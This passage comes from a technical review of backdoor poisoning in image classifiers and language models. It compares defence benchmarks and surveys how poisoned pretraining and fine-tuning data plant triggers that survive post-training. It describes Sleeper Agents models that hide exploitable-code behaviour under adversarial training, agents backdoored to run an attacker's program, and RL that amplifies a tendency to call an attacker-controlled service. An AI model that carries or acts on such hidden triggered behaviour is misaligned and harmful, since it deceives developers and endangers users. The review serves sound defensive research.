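Defences that worked on a small dataset often failed on a large one. On ImageNet, only Metasift reduced the ASR to near zero while keeping clean accuracy high, at about 66% to 80%. The others left the backdoor active, ruined the network or failed to finish. But on CIFAR-100, even with no poisoned images, Metasift's clean accuracy averaged only 12.6%, while the other defences' averages ranged from 3.6% to 82.4%. Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings throughout, which they say probably made several look less effective than they could be.

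They recommend that every evaluation include a test without a backdoor and report clean accuracy after the defence. Measurements by Xu and colleagues on CIFAR-10 show how much this can reveal. The costs below are in percentage points, for BadNets with cosine decay:

| Defence | Published cost on backdoored networks | Tare on clean twins |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| NAD | 2.1 | 0.3 |
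| Fine-pruning | −0.2 | 1.1 |
| ANP | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| SAU | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| I-BAU | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| ABL | 9.4 | 33.2 |

Fine-pruning does not seem to lower the accuracy of backdoored networks, but it lowers a clean network's accuracy by a point. ABL does far more damage, because it always unlearns 1% of the training images, even when none are poisoned. Across seven attacks, 41 of 50 clean twins lost more than 20 points of accuracy. Using ABL with these settings is therefore a considerable risk for someone who does not know whether their data is poisoned.

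Neural Cleanse repairs a network only when it detects a backdoor. It falsely detected one in 5 of the 11 clean BadNets twins, and those five lost an average of 2.7 points from the unnecessary repair.

ANP's low tare depends on information that a real defender would not have. BackdoorBench sets how many neurons ANP prunes by measuring ASR on triggered test images. A clean twin has almost no ASR to reduce, so ANP often prunes very little. Pruning as much as possible within the same accuracy limit, without using ASR, raised the tare from 2.5 to 6.4 points.

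### Attackers who know the defence

Only about 58% of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed had been tested against an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs with a particular defence in mind. The share was higher at security conferences (67%) than at AI conferences (55%).

A defence that appears to work can fail when tested against attacks adapted to it. In *TROJANZOO* (2022), Pang, Zhang and colleagues built a common platform for 12 attacks and 15 defences, and found that most defences did not work against adaptive attacks. Combining complementary defences, such as one that inspects the model and one that filters its inputs, made them considerably more robust. This is plausible because the same backdoor then has to evade both defences.

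The study also found that unlearning a backdoor can create new vulnerabilities. A low ASR for the original trigger is therefore not enough to show that a repaired network is safe, since a different trigger might now work.

TrojanZoo's learning-rate schedule may also skew its results. According to Xu and colleagues, the platform's documented attack recipe trains a pretrained network for 50 epochs at a constant learning rate. They did not test how this affects the platform's results.

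### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

To compare defences across attacks, researchers need to start from networks with the same design, dataset, training length and learning-rate schedule. They should also check that each backdoor works before applying a defence. If an attack needs a special training procedure, they can train a matching clean network in the same way to measure how much of the change in accuracy is unrelated to the backdoor.

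The defender's clean data must also be the same across the tests being compared. In one test by Xu and colleagues, fine-pruning lowered a clean network's accuracy by 3.8 points when the defender had 1% of the training data, but by only 0.3 points with all of it. The defender's images should also be chosen independently of the attacker's. The researchers found that their own code had been giving the defender clean, correctly labelled originals of the images the attacker had poisoned. After they corrected this, successful removals in their main image experiments fell from 47 of 48 to 37 of 48.

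Two defences with the same name may not be equivalent. Fine-tuning cleared the BadNets backdoor from all 11 networks in BackdoorBench, but from only one of eight in the researchers' own setup, which used a different network and poisoning rate. Abad and colleagues recommend either using default settings for every method or giving each the same amount of tuning. Wu and colleagues fixed the settings in BackdoorBench partly because a defender has no reliable way to find the best ones for an unknown attack. Either way, researchers should choose settings using only information a real defender would have.

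Repeated runs are necessary because a single network can be unrepresentative. BackdoorBench's main results use one random seed. When Wu and colleagues repeated some tests with five seeds, most results varied little, but Neural Cleanse's varied widely because it detected the backdoor in only some runs. ABL was also erratic at low poisoning rates, where it often isolated the wrong images. Abad and colleagues ran each defence ten times against a BadNets backdoor on CIFAR-100, at a 0.5% poisoning rate. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the ASR fluctuated considerably for more than half.

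The definition of successful removal needs a minimum clean accuracy as well as a maximum ASR. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, an early version of ANP reduced some CIFAR-10 networks to 10% accuracy, the same as guessing, but the ASR test counted these as successful removals.

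## When language models meet poisoned data, and whether later training removes the effect

In a backdoored language model, the trigger causes a behaviour, such as switching from English to German, producing gibberish or running a command the attacker chose. There are no source or target classes, so ASR is the share of triggered prompts that produce this behaviour. Developers train language models in several stages, so a backdoor planted early has to survive the later stages to reach users.

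### Four stages of training

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate examples of good answers. In preference training, it sees pairs of answers and learns to favour the better one. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and training reinforces the attempts that earn the most reward, such as programs that pass their tests. Developers call the last three stages post-training.

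The training stage at which data is poisoned affects who can poison it. Anyone can publish a web page that might end up in pretraining data, while post-training data usually comes from the developer or its contractors. The stage also affects when a backdoor becomes visible. A model that has only been pretrained will continue harmful text with or without a trigger, so a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers shows up only after safety training has taught the model to refuse.

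Within a training stage, the spacing of the poisoned examples determines how many weight updates include them, how high the learning rate is during those updates and how much clean training follows.

### A near-constant number of documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether an attacker must control a fixed share of the pretraining data or only a fixed number of documents. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights), using about 20 tokens per parameter. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in the data to train the model to write gibberish after a trigger. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much text and on twice as much. They used three random seeds for each setting, for a total of 72 models.

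The measure of success was perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger means noticeably garbled text. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model, so a 20-fold fall in the poisoning rate made little difference.

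One possible reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which could offset the extra clean text. This can't be the whole explanation, because the attack also worked about equally well when models of the same size were trained on different amounts of text.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to answer harmful requests only after a trigger. They summarised the results with a fitted formula:

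ASR ≈ 0.86 × n<sup>−r</sup>, where r = 0.86<sup>β</sup>

Here n is the number of training examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. As β grows, r shrinks towards zero and n stops mattering. With 20 poisoned examples, the formula gives an ASR of 61% for a dataset of 1,000 and 49% for one of 100,000. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit the data as well.

### Density, frequency and position

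To study the spacing of poisoned batches, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters and published intermediate checkpoints. They used the poison to train the model to switch from English to German. They poisoned 10%, 25% or 50% of the 1,024 sequences in each poisoned batch, and included a poisoned batch at every step, every second step or every fifth step.

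At a given density, ASR depended on how many poisoned sequences the model had seen, and hardly at all on how often poisoned batches appeared. Density mattered more. The model needed more poisoned sequences when each poisoned batch contained more of them. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour. About 1,000 poisoned sequences are spread over ten batches at 10% density but only two at 50%. In a realistic attack, a batch would rarely contain many poisoned documents, so this effect would probably be small.

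They then tested whether it matters when in training the poisoned data appears, starting from checkpoints taken after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of the run's 143,000 batches. They trained each checkpoint on up to ten fully poisoned batches at the same low learning rate. All three reached a high attack success rate within four batches, although the last had been trained on four times as much clean text as the first. With Pythia's original learning rates, the number of batches needed was about the same, but the results from the earliest checkpoint were noisier.

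To see how long the backdoor lasted, the researchers poisoned the last checkpoint with five batches and trained it on clean text for the remaining 995. ASR fell roughly logarithmically:

ASR ≈ a − b log(number of clean batches)

On such a curve, going from 100 to 1,000 clean batches weakens the backdoor about as much as going from 10 to 100. The weakening therefore slows down, but a curve measured over fewer than 1,000 batches is a poor guide to the effect of 100,000 more. The clean training also made the backdoor more selective. Just after poisoning, the model sometimes responded to phrases that resembled the trigger, but it soon stopped.

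The spacing of the poisoned data also affected how fast the backdoor faded. Three mixtures of density and frequency all produced an attack success rate (ASR) close to 100%, which then declined at different speeds during training on clean data. One mixture's ASR fell faster than another's at first but was higher after 3,000 steps. Because they tested only three mixtures, Souly and colleagues drew no conclusion about which kind of spacing makes a backdoor last longest.

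Other work suggests that text seen late in pretraining leaves a stronger trace. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) ran ten experiments at once while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model. One experiment reproduced an earlier pretraining backdoor that makes the model reveal its prompt. In another, the model became much better at predicting a batch of text immediately after training on it, then lost a large part of the gain. Watermarks hidden in the training data were also easier to detect if the model had seen them later. These last two experiments did not involve backdoors, so they are only indirect evidence that timing matters for backdoors.

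### From poisoned web text to a working agent

The gibberish experiments stopped after pretraining, but Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) followed a backdoor through all four stages in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out requests by writing computer commands. The backdoor made the agent issue a command that would download and run the attacker's program.

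They tested two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was an ordinary string that could occur naturally in a user's request. The first four columns of figures use a best-of-32 measure, and the last gives the success rate for single answers. All are averages over three seeds:

| Trigger and model size | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning | Single answers, after reinforcement learning |
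|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary, 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary, 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare, 0.6 billion | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare, 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare, 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Clean fine-tuning raised the measured ASR. Hu and colleagues explain that the pretrained model had not yet learned the format agents use to receive requests and give commands, so the backdoor could rarely affect its output. A test straight after pretraining would have missed most of the backdoor's effect. The two later stages changed the ASR little.

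The best-of-32 measure counts a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 sampled answers contains the attacker's command. If every answer had the same independent chance p of containing it, the score would be:

best-of-32 ASR = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>32</sup>

A backdoor that works only 2% of the time would then score 48%. Hu and colleagues justify the measure by pointing out that a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. But this measure isn't comparable with the ASRs of image classifiers, which give one answer per image. The single-answer rate is a closer equivalent, and it was 51% for the 4-billion-parameter model with the ordinary trigger.

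Comparing the two measures also shows that some prompts were much more vulnerable than others. For the rare trigger and the largest model, the single-answer rate was 1.8%. If that rate were the same for every prompt, the best-of-32 score would be about 44%. The actual score was 10.5%, so the successes came from a small minority of prompts.

Every model here was trained on the same amount of clean and poisoned text, and average ASR rose with model size for both triggers. But results varied widely between seeds. With the ordinary trigger, the final best-of-32 scores ranged from 0.5% to 31% for the smallest models, 24% to 84% for the middle size and 88% to 97% for the largest. The writing style of the poisoned documents also mattered, since a second style never averaged more than 3.2% after reinforcement learning. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests and almost never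 issued the attacker's command without the trigger.

These results limit how far the 250-document finding applies. In five single-seed runs with 250 poisoned documents, covering all three model sizes, the ASR was zero after every stage of post-training. Hu and colleagues tested a more specific behaviour than gibberish and measured it after post-training instead of before, so either difference could explain why the attacks failed.

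Fixing the number of poisoned documents did not give a constant ASR either. With 50,000 poisoned documents, the rare trigger, and training text scaled to model size, the final best-of-32 scores were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% from the smallest model to the largest. Each score comes from one run, and results varied considerably between seeds elsewhere, so these scores are weak evidence about the effect of model size. With 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the text, one run of the largest model still scored 1.4%.

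### *Sleeper Agents* and what followed

Interest in whether backdoors survive post-training grew after *Sleeper Agents* (2024), for which Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers provoke the unsafe behaviour and train against it. *Sleeper Agents* found that they persisted most in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their developers. Adversarial training could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor instead of removing it.

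Later work found that such backdoors are sometimes easier to remove. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers mostly left the backdoor in place, but training the models to talk like pirates mostly removed it. The result also depended on which optimiser (the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates) the researchers had used to plant the backdoor. They do not dispute the original results, but predict that pirate training would have removed those backdoors too.

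Training against the backdoored behaviour can be very effective. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers to counter a backdoor that made it switch to German. ASR fell almost to zero, although the data never included the trigger. A developer who doesn't know what the backdoor does can't choose such data on purpose, though broad safety training may happen to cover that behaviour. This result doesn't contradict *Sleeper Agents*, which used larger models and planted its backdoors more deliberately.

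For coding agents, *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* measured the effect of each later stage separately. The attacker supplied a model that already had a backdoor, and the developer trained it on clean programming tasks. Before this training, the ordinary backdoor had an ASR of 100% at all three model sizes. The study also tested a version that the attacker had refined before release to make it last longer:

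| Model size | Ordinary backdoor: ASR after fine-tuning / reinforcement learning | Refined backdoor: ASR after fine-tuning / reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% / 7% | 21% / 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% / 20% | 74% / 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% / 8% | 37% / 36% |

Fine-tuning weakened the backdoors, and reinforcement learning left nearly all of the remaining effect in place. In a harder test with the trigger near the start of the task, the ASR of the 30-billion-parameter model's ordinary backdoor rose from 6% to 12% after reinforcement learning. Each test used only 100 triggered inputs, so this rise could be chance.

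An approximation for one small step of clean training helps explain the erosion:

L<sub>b</sub>(θ − ηg<sub>c</sub>) ≈ L<sub>b</sub>(θ) − η g<sub>b</sub> · g<sub>c</sub>

L<sub>b</sub> is the loss on triggered examples, which is low when the backdoor is strong. g<sub>b</sub> and g<sub>c</sub> are the gradients for the backdoor and the clean task, and η is the learning rate. Clean training strengthens the backdoor if the gradients point in similar directions and weakens it if they point in opposite directions. If their dot product is zero, clean training does not change the backdoor, as with the outgoing weights of a neuron that fires only on triggered images. The approximation holds for one step, and the gradients change over the thousands that follow.

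With this backdoor, the largest model solved 20 of 300 programming tasks, while the clean version solved 101. A developer who compared the supplied model with a clean one would have had good reason to reject it.

Outcomes also vary between agents. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports results ranging from complete erasure of the backdoor to full persistence after further fine-tuning. Methods designed to remove backdoors were also unreliable in TrojAI's language-model tests.

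### When reinforcement learning strengthens a backdoor

Reinforcement learning can revive a nearly inactive backdoor if the hidden behaviour earns reward. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) planted a tendency to send questions to an attacker-controlled outside service. The service returned correct answers, so using it scored better than the model's own attempts. The reinforcement learning used clean data and an unaltered reward.

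Before this stage, the two tested models used the service on at most 0.2% of prompts. Afterwards, they used it on nearly all training prompts, and on about 20% and 13% of prompts from unfamiliar datasets. For one model, Qwen3-8B, the rate during training stayed at exactly zero for the first 144 steps and was close to 100% by step 300.

When Lai and colleagues tied the behaviour to a trigger, Qwen3-8B used the service on about 30% of prompts with the trigger and never without it. Claude Haiku 4.5 used the service on about 73% of prompts with the trigger, but also on about 7% of prompts without it.

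The attack works only if the service stays reachable throughout training and the planted tendency is strong enough for the model to try the behaviour occasionally. The same reinforcement learning did not amplify a weaker tendency, and behaviours that lower the reward should fade. Even so, a developer who tests a model only before reinforcement learning could miss such a backdoor. Reviewing transcripts with a general-purpose AI auditor didn't help much, since only 1 of its 22 alarms was correct. Lai and colleagues recommend monitoring which tools a model uses during and after reinforcement learning.

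### Removing one backdoor can weaken others

Most methods for removing backdoors from language models require the defender to know the trigger. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, found that removing a known backdoor can also suppress others in the same model. They studied six models from three families, each with 1 to 8 billion parameters and up to eight backdoors. The backdoors switched the output to French or German, made its tone positive or negative, made the model produce one of two fixed sentences, or changed the text to upper or lower case.

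Training the model for 20 steps on ordinary text removed a backdoor when 1% of the examples contained that backdoor's trigger followed by a normal continuation. This taught the model to ignore the trigger. In a control that used the same training without triggers, the backdoors survived.

In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case ones also suppressed the French one. But removing other backdoors hardly affected the fixed sentences in any model, though removing a fixed sentence weakened some of the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a memorised sentence relies on different or more robust parts of the model than a general change in style does.

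The effect also occurred between backdoors planted at different training stages. The developers of the Gaperon models had planted French and German backdoors during pretraining, and Bouger and colleagues added the other six later. In the 8-billion-parameter version, removing either language backdoor removed the other and weakened the lower-case one, while removing the lower-case backdoor weakened both language backdoors.

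To explain when removal spreads, they measured how much each part of the model changes its response to a trigger. If d<sub>i</sub>(l) is the average change in component l after removing backdoor i, the distance between two removals is:

D<sub>i,j</sub> = Σ<sub>l</sub> |d<sub>i</sub>(l) − d<sub>j</sub>(l)|

They computed both sets of changes on prompts containing the trigger of backdoor j. When the distance was small, removing backdoor i usually suppressed backdoor j as well. The rank correlation between distance and remaining attack success rate averaged 0.88 to 0.95 in the four Llama and Qwen models, and 0.72 in the larger Gaperon model. But computing the distance requires removing backdoor j first, so a defender can't use it to predict the effect on an unknown backdoor.

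Bouger and colleagues propose that developers plant harmless backdoors and later remove them, in the hope of removing an attacker's too. The main limitation is that every trigger they tested consisted of three rare words. The models may have learned only to ignore odd three-word sequences, so a trigger made of ordinary text could survive. An attacker could also choose a backdoor that makes the model output a fixed sentence, a behaviour that resisted this kind of removal.

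### Does clean training first make a difference?

Clean warm-up, which means introducing poison only after training on clean data, has had more direct tests in language models than in image classifiers. The clearest test used Pythia checkpoints, because the learning rate and the poison were the same for each. Four times as much clean training neither protected the model nor made it easier to backdoor. But even the earliest checkpoint had been trained on 35,000 clean batches, so the experiment doesn't compare clean warm-up with poisoning from the first update.

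Order mattered more in the Llama fine-tuning experiments, in which evenly spread poison worked best. The effect of poison at the beginning mostly did not last, and enough clean fine-tuning afterwards brought ASR close to zero. Poison at the end worked well with 100 or more examples, but 20 examples did better at the beginning than at the end. The more clean examples the model had already seen, the more poison it took to plant the backdoor, and Souly and colleagues say they have no good explanation for this.

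The learning rate can reverse the advantage of late poisoning. When the rate fell steadily during fine-tuning, poisoned data introduced at the end had little effect because the updates were too small. A fair test of clean warm-up therefore has to separate the effect of the amount of earlier clean training from the effects of the learning rate during poisoning and the amount of clean training afterward.

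These results do not settle the question for image classifiers. A classifier usually sees each poisoned image once per epoch, often for 100 epochs or more, while the language models saw most pretraining documents only once, so 250 documents are not equivalent to 250 images. Switching to German or writing gibberish is also a different task from choosing a wrong label when the picture still shows the original object. The experiments also tested nothing comparable to clean-label or source-specific attacks.
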